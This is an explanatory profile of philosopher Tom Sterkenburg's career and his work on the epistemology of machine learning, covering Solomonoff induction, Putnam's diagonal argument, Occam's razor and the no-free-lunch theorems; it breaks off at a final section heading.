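# Tom Sterkenburg: career and work on the epistemology of machine learning

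## Who is Tom Sterkenburg, and what question runs through his work?

Tom F. Sterkenburg is a philosopher of science who works on the epistemology of machine learning. He asks whether, and on what grounds, people may believe the conclusions that learning algorithms draw from data. He leads a research group at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), part of LMU Munich's philosophy faculty, where researchers apply logic and mathematics to philosophical problems. He is due to move to the London School of Economics (LSE). His main topic is induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century what justifies induction, if anything does. Machine learning is induction by computer, and it has a mathematical theory of when such learning succeeds. In most of his publications, Sterkenburg applies that theory to the philosophical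 dispute.

The epistemology of AI is a small field, and Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that it has yet to become an established part of philosophy. Beisbart's opening example is AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data suggest that a high share of these predictions are very accurate. This record seems to entitle people to believe the system's next prediction, but it is harder to say why. Many philosophers who write about such systems worry about their opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system gives a particular output. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, remarks that deep neural networks have drawn attention towards interpretability and away from the traditional worry about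 whether inductive inference is reliable. His own work has mostly focused on reliability.

### Degrees, posts and grants

Sterkenburg came to philosophy from computing. According to his website, he has a BSc in Artificial Intelligence from VU University Amsterdam, an MSc in History and Philosophy of Science from Utrecht and an MSc in Logic from the University of Amsterdam, all cum laude. His earliest paper on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is a co-written comment from 2012 on an article by Thorn and Schurz. It already deals with meta-induction, the strategy of predicting by following whichever predictors have done best so far.

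From 2013 to 2018 he worked on his doctorate in the Machine Learning group at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, and in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Groningen. His supervisors were Jan-Willem Romeijn from Groningen and Peter Grünwald from CWI and Leiden University. He defended his thesis, *Universal Prediction*, on 18 January 2018. It argues against the idea of a single method that could learn from any data, as CWI reported in *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*.

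The thesis won the Wolfgang Stegmüller Award of the German Society for Analytic Philosophy (GAP). According to GAP's *The Wolfgang Stegmüller Award*, the society gives the €12,000 prize every three years at its congress, usually to three works. Candidates must be no older than 40 and have no permanent academic post. GAP doesn't date its earlier awards, but it lists *Universal Prediction* among the works honoured before its 2022 congress, so the thesis won between its defence and that year.

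By the time of his defence, Sterkenburg was already in Munich, where he was a postdoctoral fellow at the MCMP from 2017 to 2020. He spent part of that time on Gerhard Schurz's attempt to justify induction through meta-induction. He also worked on a Bayesian theory of confirmation (how evidence should change degrees of belief) for when scientists think up new hypotheses along the way.

His next post was funded by a grant from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research. The grant scheme, "Eigene Stelle" ("own position"), covers the applicant's salary so that researchers without a permanent job can carry out a project they designed. His project, which the DFG lists as *The Epistemology of Statistical Learning Theory*, concerned the standard mathematical framework for analysing machine learning methods. It ran for 36 months with 299,900 euros,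 according to MCMP's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. Sterkenburg dates it from 2020 to 2023, while the DFG gives 2019 as the starting year. Its three stages dealt in turn with the limits of inductive inference, the preference for simplicity known as Occam's razor, and the puzzling success of deep neural networks. In the same years he proved new mathematical results on learning by computable methods, including a negative answer to an open problem that computer scientists had announced at the Conference on Learning Theory.

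Since 2023 he has led an Emmy Noether group at LMU Munich, with a project called *From Bias to Knowledge* that runs until 2029. The DFG's Emmy Noether programme funds early-career researchers to set up and run an independent research group, normally for six years, as a route to a professorship. His group is also associated with the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML).

The Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities also presented him with its Karl-Heinz Hoffmann Prize on 6 December 2025. The prize alternates between the humanities and the natural sciences, according to MCML's *Tom Sterkenburg Wins Karl-Heinz Hoffmann Prize of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences* (2025). In June 2026 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gave him its Simon Award for early-career researchers.

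Sterkenburg's latest move is to LSE in London, which announced in *Staff news* (2026), dated 29 April, that he would join as Assistant Professor of Philosophy with a focus on AI. His start date is less clear. LSE's *Assistant Professor*, an advertisement that appears to be for this post, gave a start date of 1 September 2026. In April, Sterkenburg said only "the coming year", and IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner* (2026) says he will take up the position "next year", which would be 2027. The later date looks likelier, since IACAP wrote in June 2026, after the appointment, while the advertisement came before it.

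### The problem of induction

Suppose every bowl of cold oatmeal someone has eaten tasted bad, and they conclude that the next one will too. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the past bowls don't logically guarantee how the next one will taste. Researchers go beyond their evidence in the same way whenever they infer a law or a forecast from measurements.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone could have for reasoning inductively. Sterkenburg (2023) reconstructs Hume's argument in *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*, a pair of lectures for a summer school in Stuttgart. Inductive reasoning depends on the assumption that the world is friendly to induction, meaning roughly that observed patterns carry over to unobserved cases. A reason for that assumption would have to be either deductive or inductive. No deductive reason can work, because a world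 in which the patterns stop tomorrow involves no contradiction. An inductive reason would appeal to experience, arguing that the world must be friendly to induction because induction has worked so far. But that argument is itself an induction, so it relies on the assumption it was meant to support.

Hume argued that people have no non-circular reason to expect induction to succeed, not that it will fail. This makes his argument harder to answer, because no run of successes can refute it.

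A computer that learns from data also generalizes from past cases to new ones, so the same argument applies to it. But machine learning changes the debate in one way. Philosophers of science have long tried both to describe the scientific method and to justify it, and describing it has proved nearly as hard as justifying it. A learning algorithm is already fully described, so we can work out exactly what it will output for any data and prove theorems about how often it will be wrong.

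### Bowls of oatmeal: algorithm, error, risk and bias

The oatmeal example comes from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), which uses it as a toy case of classification, the task of sorting things into categories. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. The aim is to predict from these features whether a bowl will be tasty.

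A classifier is a rule that assigns the label "tasty" or "not tasty" to each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. A learning algorithm is a rule that takes data and returns a prediction or, as here, a classifier. The data are a training sample of bowls that somebody has already tasted, each with its correct label.

Two numbers measure how good a classifier is. Write *h* for the classifier and *S* for the training sample. The training error is the share of mistakes on the training data:

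training error of *h* = (number of bowls in *S* that *h* labels wrongly) ÷ (number of bowls in *S*)

The true risk is the probability of a mistake on a new case. To define it, learning theorists assume that some unknown probability distribution *D* governs which bowls turn up and how they taste:

true risk of *h* = probability that *h* mislabels a new bowl drawn from *D*

They also assume that the training bowls were drawn independently from the same *D*. Without some such link, the sample would carry no information about new bowls. Under *D*, the same kind of bowl may be tasty on most days and not on others, and then even the best possible classifier has a risk above zero.

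Anyone with the training sample can calculate the training error. They care about the true risk, but they cannot calculate it because they do not know *D*.

Suppose the sample contains one bowl of each kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and all six bowls tasted bad. Four of the 256 classifiers fit this sample without a mistake, and they differ only on the two kinds not sampled. For simplicity, assume that each of the eight kinds is equally likely to turn up and that its features fully determine its taste.

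| Bowls that the classifier labels tasty | Training error | True risk if no bowl is tasty | True risk if all hot, bright bowls are tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hot, bright and reeking | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Hot, bright and not reeking | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All hot, bright bowls | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The training error is zero in every row, so the data can't determine which of the four to choose. A learning algorithm that fits the data must still return one of them, and it chooses based on its inductive bias, the assumptions that let it go beyond its data and that make it succeed in some situations and fail in others. "Bias" here doesn't imply prejudice. An algorithm with no inductive bias could repeat the labels of the six sampled kinds but couldn't predict the labels of the remaining two.

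In statistical learning theory, an inductive bias takes the form of a restricted list of classifiers, as Sterkenburg explains in the second Stuttgart lecture. Suppose an algorithm may use only rules that look at one feature, such as "tasty if hot", or at none. That leaves eight of the 256 classifiers. Of these, only the rule that no bowl is tasty fits the sample perfectly, so the algorithm returns it. The algorithm has learned the truth from six bowls if oatmeal is always bad, but it will be wrong about a quarter of new bowls if heat and brightness together make oatmeal good. An algorithm that predicts that every untried kind of bowl is tasty would succeed in the second case and fail in the first.

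Most people will feel that the first algorithm is the more sensible. The difficulty is to say why without assuming something about oatmeal.

### What could justify a method that rests on assumptions?

Hume's problem returns here in a more exact form. To defend an algorithm by claiming that the world matches its inductive bias, one needs a reason to believe that claim. As in Hume's original argument, logic cannot establish it, and experience can support it only through another induction.

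Learning theorists prove that some learning procedures are better than others, and one they recommend is minimizing error on the training data. Yet some computer scientists and philosophers have concluded from a family of mathematical results, the no-free-lunch theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. In its strongest form, this conclusion would mean that an algorithm that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data is no more justified than one that picks the classifier with the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask how there can be a learning theory at all if learning algorithms can have no formal justification.

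Throughout his publications, Sterkenburg asks what can justify a method of learning from data, given that every such method rests on assumptions. This question is narrower than whether people should trust AI, which also involves fairness, safety and the motives of those who deploy a system. But it extends beyond machine learning, because any answer would also bear on scientific reasoning, at least to the extent that scientists follow rules that could be written down.

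Sterkenburg has been looking for a position between two that he finds unattractive: giving up on justification, as the sceptic does, and postulating that the world is friendly to learning, as the metaphysician does. The final report to the DFG on his statistical learning theory project describes a middle ground, in which a method can be justified relative to the assumptions its user brings to a problem. Whether that is enough depends on what one wants from a justification, and a reader who shares Hume's worry about induction may feel that it has only moved to the assumptions.

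No middle ground would be needed if some method could learn whatever there was to learn without any restrictive assumptions. Computer scientists had a serious, mathematically precise candidate for such a method, and Sterkenburg spent his doctorate examining it.

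## Can there be a universal method of prediction?

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the best-known candidate for a universal prediction method in 1964. In *Universal Prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg concluded that no method, including Solomonoff's, can be universal. He returned to the argument in a book chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), partly because researchers now cite Solomonoff's idea when trying to explain the success of deep neural networks.

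### Predicting a string of bits

Both works use the same simple setting, in which a source produces 0s and 1s one at a time. Before each new bit, a predictor uses all the earlier bits to assign probabilities to 0 and 1. This setting leaves out much of science, such as designing experiments and inventing theories, but it applies beyond binary data because most other data can be encoded as bits.

The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the log loss:

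log loss = −log₂(probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came up)

A predictor that gave the correct bit a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and infinite for 0. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the total loss on a sequence *x* is −log₂ μ(*x*), where μ(*x*) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each successive bit of *x*.

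Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses of "universal". A universally reliable method would arrive at the correct probabilities whatever process generated the data. No method can do this without some restriction on the process, because a process could always produce the bit to which the method gave the lower probability. A universally optimal method would do about as well as any other method on every sequence. This is a more modest aim, because an optimal method can still fail on data where every other method fails too. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the 1930s, arguing that it will succeed if any method will.

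### Mixing all computable predictors

Optimality looks achievable because there are limits on what can count as a prediction method. If someone can spell out a method as explicit steps, a computer can carry it out. This is roughly the Church-Turing thesis, which is generally accepted. Every computer program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number the computable predictors 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give predictor *i* a positive weight *w*(*i*). The weights must add up to at most 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. The mixture then gives a sequence *x* the probability

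ξ(*x*) = *w*(1)μ₁(*x*) + *w*(2)μ₂(*x*) + *w*(3)μ₃(*x*) + …

and its probability for a 1 after *x* is ξ(*x*1) ÷ ξ(*x*). In practice this means that predictors gain or lose weight according to how well they have done so far.

A short calculation shows how good the mixture is. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*)μᵢ(*x*)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

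−log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(*x*) − log₂ *w*(*i*)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is predictor *i*'s total loss. So the mixture loses at most −log₂ *w*(*i*) bits more than predictor *i*. For a predictor with weight 1/8, this bound is 3 bits, regardless of how long the sequence is or what produced it.

Suppose a mixture contains only two predictors. One has weight 1/8 and assigns probability 1 to the alternating sequence 010101…, while the other has weight 7/8 and always gives each outcome probability 1/2. If the bits do alternate, the losses are as follows.

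| Rounds | Loss of the 50-50 predictor | Loss of the mixture | Weight now on alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 bits | 2.09 bits | 53% |
| 10 | 10 bits | 2.99 bits | 99% |
| 100 | 100 bits | just under 3 bits | almost 100% |

If the bits don't alternate, the mixture drops the first predictor at its first mistake and ends up only 0.19 bits behind the second.

If the pool included all computable predictors, the mixture would perform within a fixed margin of every method anyone could program, so it would seem to be universally optimal.

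### Putnam's diagonal argument

However, the mixture is not itself computable, so no one could program it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the underlying argument in 1963, as an attack on Rudolf Carnap. Carnap was developing an inductive logic, in which a formula would give the degree to which evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required such a formula to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no formula can meet both requirements.

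The simplified version of his proof takes any computable method and builds a sequence to defeat it:

1. Run the method on the bits so far.
2. Write down whichever bit it gave a probability of 0.5 or less. If both got exactly 0.5, write 0.
3. Repeat.

The method loses at least 1 bit in each round, so it loses at least 100 bits in 100 rounds. These steps form a computer program, so a second program can run them, predict every bit with certainty and lose nothing. The gap between their losses grows without limit, so the first method is not optimal. It isn't reliable either, since it never learns this computable sequence.

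The sequence that defeats a method may be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 0 as (number of 0s so far + 1) ÷ (number of bits so far + 2). It starts at 1/2, so we write 0. The rule now gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1, which brings it back to 1/2. Repeating these steps produces 010101…, which is easy to predict. We could improve the rule by mixing in a predictor for alternating sequences, but the mixture would also be computable, so the same procedure would produce another sequence that defeats it.

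Putnam thought that scientists escape this problem because they test whatever hypotheses people happen to propose, and keep one until the data refute it. Sterkenburg replies that Carnap could have said the same, because a Bayesian can draw on the same outside supply of hypotheses that Putnam's procedure depends on. Once someone specifies where the hypotheses come from, the procedure is a fixed method and the diagonal argument applies to it. Sterkenburg sees two remaining possibilities, and both sound dubious to him. Either there are computable patterns that science can never discover, or scientists come up with hypotheses in a way that no computer could reproduce.

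### Solomonoff and Levin's way out

Carnap responded by giving up the demand that a method find every computable pattern. Solomonoff, who had known Carnap in Chicago as a student, kept that demand and in effect relaxed the other. He knew that the mixture of all computable predictors was not computable, and he proposed other definitions too. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, later made the idea rigorous.

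Their solution resembles a familiar one in the theory of computation. Some programs run forever on certain inputs without giving an answer. No computer can list all the programs that always give an answer and no others. If one could, we could write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list on *n*, and adds 1 to its answer. The new program would always give an answer, so it should be on the list, but it would differ from every program there. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes programs that may run forever. When the *n*th program gives no answer for *n*, the new program gives none either, so the two need not differ. A computer can list all the programs in this larger class, and a single universal program can simulate every one of them.

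Levin did something similar for probabilities. He required only that they be semi-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better lower bounds on them, such as 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.29, without showing how close these are to the true value. He also let the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing bits altogether. A computer can list all of these looser probability assignments, and a suitable mixture of them is also semi-computable, so this larger pool, unlike the pool of computable predictors, contains its own mixtures. Solomonoff induction uses such a mixture to predict.

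But a predictor needs the probability that the next bit is 1 given the earlier bits, which is the ratio ξ(*x*1) ÷ ξ(*x*). Lower bounds on two numbers don't give a lower bound on their ratio. If the current bounds are 0.20 for ξ(*x*1) and 0.40 for ξ(*x*), their ratio is 0.5, but if they later improve to 0.21 and 0.60, it falls to 0.35.

The predictions are not even semi-computable. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved this in 2015, as Sterkenburg acknowledges. His *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) gives a simpler proof, close to Putnam's original one. If the predictions were semi-computable, a computer could write 1s until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 rose above 0.5. This would have to happen at some point, because the predictor is assumed to learn every computable sequence, including an endless run of 1s. The computer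 could then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the bound rose above 0.5 again, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, but infinitely often the predictor would give a 1 a probability above 0.5 just before a 0. It would therefore never learn the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable one.

One could relax the standard again and accept predictions that a computer can approximate in the long run, with estimates that may move both up and down. Solomonoff induction meets that standard. But every other method that meets it then counts as a rival, and Putnam's original argument shows that none of these methods is optimal among them all. The same problem arises at each further level of the standard hierarchy of computability. Sterkenburg writes that no definition gives a universal method and that "Putnam was right."

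In practice, anyone using the predictor has to stop approximating at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable method, which will fail on some sequence. If no computable rule does, it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the method.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction can appeal to its reliability. If a computable process generates the data, it will, with probability 1, converge on the correct probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take such processes to include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on the subject, say that the theory may solve the problem of induction. Sterkenburg quotes a stronger claim by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that it "arguably solved the century-old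 induction problem".

This guarantee covers every law that anyone could state precisely enough to calculate with, but it depends on the world being computable. The Church-Turing thesis concerns what people can calculate, and nature may not have the same limits. The assumption is much weaker than those scientists usually make, but Hume's argument still applies to it. Sterkenburg also points out that if the method no longer has to be computable, the original mixture of computable predictors is just as reliable and much easier to interpret.

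### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff induction is also famous for favouring simplicity, which a second definition makes easier to see. In this definition, a universal computer runs a series of coin flips as its program, and the probability of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A given 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so sequences with short programs tend to get more probability. The length of the shortest program that produces a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity. A million 0s have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but for most sequences of a million coin flips, no program is much shorter than the sequence.

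Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument that he finds suggested in many writings on the theory, including Li and Vitányi's textbook:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences.
2. These predictors are reliable.
3. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

This seems to prove that simplicity leads to the truth, without assuming that the world is simple. People have long wanted such a proof, and it would be remarkable if this one worked.

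Sterkenburg's reply uses a representation theorem, a proof that two different-looking definitions pick out the same objects. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter had shown that the coin-flip and mixture definitions yield exactly the same set of predictors. Choosing a universal computer in the first corresponds to choosing the weights in the second. In terms of mixtures, the first premise is that these predictors assume a semi-computable source, and the second is that they are reliable if the source is semi-computable. Together, the premises show only that methods built on an assumption work when the assumption is true. The assumption can be called a preference for simplicity, but then the proof assumes that the world is simple in the same sense.

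In 2017 Sterkenburg weakened the link with simplicity further by generalizing the theorem to biased coins. If a coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, an input of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12%, while an input of five 0s has a probability of 0.001%, so shorter inputs are no longer always more likely. Yet every Solomonoff predictor can also be defined using this coin and a suitably different computer. The preference for short programs therefore depends on how the predictors are defined. They are reliable because the mixture includes every semi-computable source, which is true under any definition.

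Kolmogorov complexity is hard to defend as the true measure of simplicity, because a program's length depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a run of 0s. In an ordinary language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever". But in some "gruesome" languages the second program is shorter, and someone who uses one of those may expect a 1 after ten 0s.

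Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, since its effect on the predictions shrinks as the data grow. People can also put what they already know, even all of existing science, in front of the data, so that the sequence is long from the start. Their argument rests on the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the complexities that two machines assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant.

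This seems sound as practical advice, but it doesn't make simplicity objective. The constant can be arbitrarily large, because for any particular sequence someone can choose a second machine that makes the difference in complexity as big as they like. The predictions converge with probability 1 if the source is computable, but Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine there are a second machine and a sequence on which the two never come to agree. This corrected his 2016 paper, which had called such predictors asymptotically equivalent. Existing science can't help against Hume, because that knowledge is a product of induction. Solomonoff searched for an objective machine for years, but eventually accepted the choice as a subjective element that expresses prior information.

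### A gold standard for machine learning?

Solomonoff also suggested that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn. This may be the best defence, because anyone who makes it openly accepts that nobody can run the method. Philosophers often study ideals of rationality that people can't meet but can try to approximate. An obvious way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to limit the number of steps that each program may run, which makes the result computable. The result approaches the ideal as the limit rises. Progress in machine learning through ever more computing power might then look like a gradual approach to Solomonoff's predictor.

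Sterkenburg objects that this description fits any method. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within the chosen limit, imitates only that predictor. The predictor then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, even if it is the 50-50 predictor, which never learns anything. So although today's systems approximate the ideal in this sense, that does nothing to explain why they work.

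The theory supports all universal machines equally, so a proposal to fix a sensible machine first and approximate that needs a separate argument for why the machine is sensible. Sterkenburg thinks this argument would look much like a case for a particular inductive bias. Without it, he finds little in the advice to approximate the ideal beyond "include as many hypotheses as you can", and he questions whether so much math was needed to reach that conclusion.

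Neth makes a related argument, that two defenses of the method conflict. Defenders answer the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of machine by saying that different versions converge as the data grow. They also answer the objection that the method isn't computable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations don't always converge with one another. Defenders who rely on approximations are left with the arbitrary choice of machine, while those who insist on convergence have a method that can't guide any person or computer.

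Neth and Sterkenburg agree on the underlying reason, which is that any approximation someone can run is computable and so loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg advises researchers to stop trying to approximate universality and instead work out what inductive bias their learning algorithms have and for which kinds of data it is appropriate.

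## If no learning method is universal, what can justify using one?

In the 1990s, David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that no learning algorithm is better than any other, because each does well in some situations and badly in others. In their 2021 paper, Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject this conclusion.

### Three breakfasts

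In their simplest example, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. An algorithm specifies a prediction for each of the seven records it might face: no data, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN. Since each prediction can be T or N, there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

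The table gives the number of mistakes that three of them make. All three predict T on the first day.

| History | Always predict T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 algorithms. For any algorithm, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong days, so the eight histories produce all eight possible patterns. Every algorithm therefore has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The average error is 1/2, the same as for random guessing.

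Wolpert's original theorems concern only classification mistakes on cases outside the training sample. In the earlier example with six sampled kinds of bowl, there are four possible combinations of tastes for the two unsampled kinds. Whatever a classifier predicts, it gets both kinds right in one combination, one right in two combinations, and neither right in one.

In Wolpert's interpretation, "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. He applied this even to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. He held that anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that did worst on the test, has just as much justification.

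### What the average assumes

The average of 1/2 depends on treating all eight histories as equally likely. Under this assumption, if the first two bowls were bad, only NNT and NNN remain, and the third bowl has a 50% chance of being good. In a longer series, the chance would still be 50% after a thousand bad bowls. So the uniform average assumes that past data carry no information about new cases. No algorithm can learn anything under that assumption, so all of them do equally well.

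Wolpert puts the burden on an algorithm's users to show that the real distribution of learning problems favours it. Some critics accepted that burden and asserted that our world is regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have refused it, because accepting it commits them to defending a claim about the whole world, which Hume had argued nobody can do without circularity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead ask Wolpert to justify his own uniform distribution. Philosophers and statisticians have long since given up the idea that equal degrees of belief are the neutral choice. If the probabilities are meant as physical chances instead, it is hard to see why the universe would draw learning problems from a distribution at all.

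Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever advocated the uniform distribution. He calls it a tool for proving other results, such as that an algorithm that beats random guessing on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. He adds that knowing the real distribution isn't uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm, which seems right. But when he claims that anti-cross-validation wins on "as many" problems as it loses, he still counts every problem equally, and this count matters to a user only if the problems deserve equal weight.

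A weaker theorem holds without the uniform average. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Putnam's diagonal argument is one instance of this.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results that also need no average. He considers methods that predict the next bit of an endless sequence, where a method succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After the last mistake, the method's predictions fix the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it learns is determined by a finite opening string. There are only countably many such strings, so the method learns at most countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, a larger infinity.

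Belot also shows that every method has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite bit and succeeds on none of the sequences the original learns. But he proves that, in this setting, some methods are still better than others. Given any method and a sequence it can't learn, we can build a new method that switches between the old one and a rule for that sequence after every mistake. The new method learns everything the old one did, plus the extra sequence. This construction can improve on any method, so there is no best one.

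### Algorithms that ask for a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution starts from how people use learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems concern data-only algorithms, which draw a conclusion from data alone. Many standard algorithms are model-dependent, meaning that they also take a model class as input.

Their main example is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the classifier with the lowest training error in a given model class. The oatmeal algorithm limited to rules about a single feature was an instance of ERM. ERM can't return anything without a model class, and the user supplies most of the inductive bias by choosing one. We can therefore ask separately whether ERM makes good use of the class it is given.

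Suppose that for every classifier in the class, the training error is within 0.03 of the true risk, and that the best classifier has a risk of 0.10. Then:

1. The best classifier has a training error of at most 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13.
2. ERM chooses the classifier with the lowest training error, so its choice also has a training error of at most 0.13.
3. The true risk of its choice is therefore at most 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16.

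The 0.03 has to hold for every classifier in the class at once. With a large sample, the training error of a single classifier picked in advance will usually be close to its true risk, just as a long run of flips reveals a coin's bias. But ERM picks its classifier after seeing the data, and in a large class some bad classifier may fit the data by luck.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a related bound for finite classes. Averaged over possible samples of *n* cases, ERM's risk exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most

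√(ln(number of classifiers) ÷ 2*n*)

For 1,000 cases, this is about 0.03 with eight classifiers and about 0.08 with a million. For many infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces the logarithm. The bound holds for every distribution *D*, provided the cases are independent draws from it.

Anti-ERM returns the classifier with the highest training error. By the same reasoning, this classifier is close to the worst in the class. If the worst has a risk of 0.80, anti-ERM's choice has a risk of at least 0.80 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.74. Someone could call the two methods equally justified only if they saw no difference between getting nearly the best and nearly the worst classifier from their own model class.

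This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. When *D* is drawn from his uniform distribution and the sample is large enough for the bound to be tight, nearly every classifier in the class has a risk close to 1/2, so ERM and anti-ERM do equally well. Anti-ERM can beat ERM in some situations, but with enough data this happens only when the best and worst classifiers in the class are about equally good.

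Wolpert had instead attributed the apparent conflict to learning theorists counting mistakes on all cases, including those in the training sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including the training cases often makes almost no difference. With 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training cases, including them changes the measured risk by less than about one in a million on average.

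### Cross-validation and its opposite

The argument for cross-validation is nearly the same. In a simplified version, the user trains several algorithms on the first half of the data, tests the resulting classifiers on the second half, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Choosing a classifier this way is ERM with the trained classifiers as the model class. For *m* algorithms and *n* cases, the expected risk is at most √(ln *m* ÷ *n*) above that of the best algorithm trained on half the data. With ten algorithms and 1,000 cases, the difference is at most about 0.05. The expected risk of anti-cross-validation is similarly close to that of the worst algorithm.

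Wolpert objects that such guarantees hold the truth fixed, although nobody knows it, and average over possible samples, although the scientist has only one sample and knows what is in it. He would rather fix the sample and average over possible truths. That requires a prior distribution over truths, so the disagreement is partly the old dispute between Bayesians and other statisticians.

The objection is right that a good average over samples doesn't guarantee that the one classifier a user ends up with is good. But this doesn't make the two methods equivalent. The bound for ERM still holds after averaging over any prior, and the same is true for cross-validation. So with enough data, anti-cross-validation can match cross-validation on average only if the candidate algorithms are about equally good. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct cases where anti-cross-validation does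 better, and he speculates that some asymmetry in head-to-head comparisons might one day provide a rationale for cross-validation.

### Does this only move the problem to the model?

ERM's guarantee is worth little if every classifier in the model class is bad, and a reason to think the class contains a good one will usually rest on another induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this could lead to an endless regress.

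Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who defend a local view of induction. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused two claims. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. On this view, the sceptic can no longer accuse people of arguing in a circle, only of relying on a regress in which each assumption needs a further one to justify it. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, but they think the local view is closer to how people actually inquire.

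So the reply only moves the problem for anyone who wants what Hume asked for. Belot's results make this worse, because once a user has filled in a model class, the method becomes an ordinary data-only method that fails in most situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show something more modest, which is that the no-free-lunch theorems add nothing to Hume's original problem and that people can evaluate a method separately from the assumptions they give it. It's also easier to argue about whether the taste of oatmeal depends on a single feature than about whether the universe is suited to learning.

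The separation isn't perfect. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that using ERM with any model class assumes that the evidence so far isn't misleading, which is itself a bias. They reply that this bias comes from assuming that the data are drawn independently from one distribution, which is already part of the learning problem. If the distribution changes after training, the guarantee no longer applies. Some popular algorithms, such as predicting the label of the most similar past case, have no obvious model class. Deep neural networks have one, but it is so large that it does little to narrow down which classifier the training procedure will find.

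### Justifying induction by its track record

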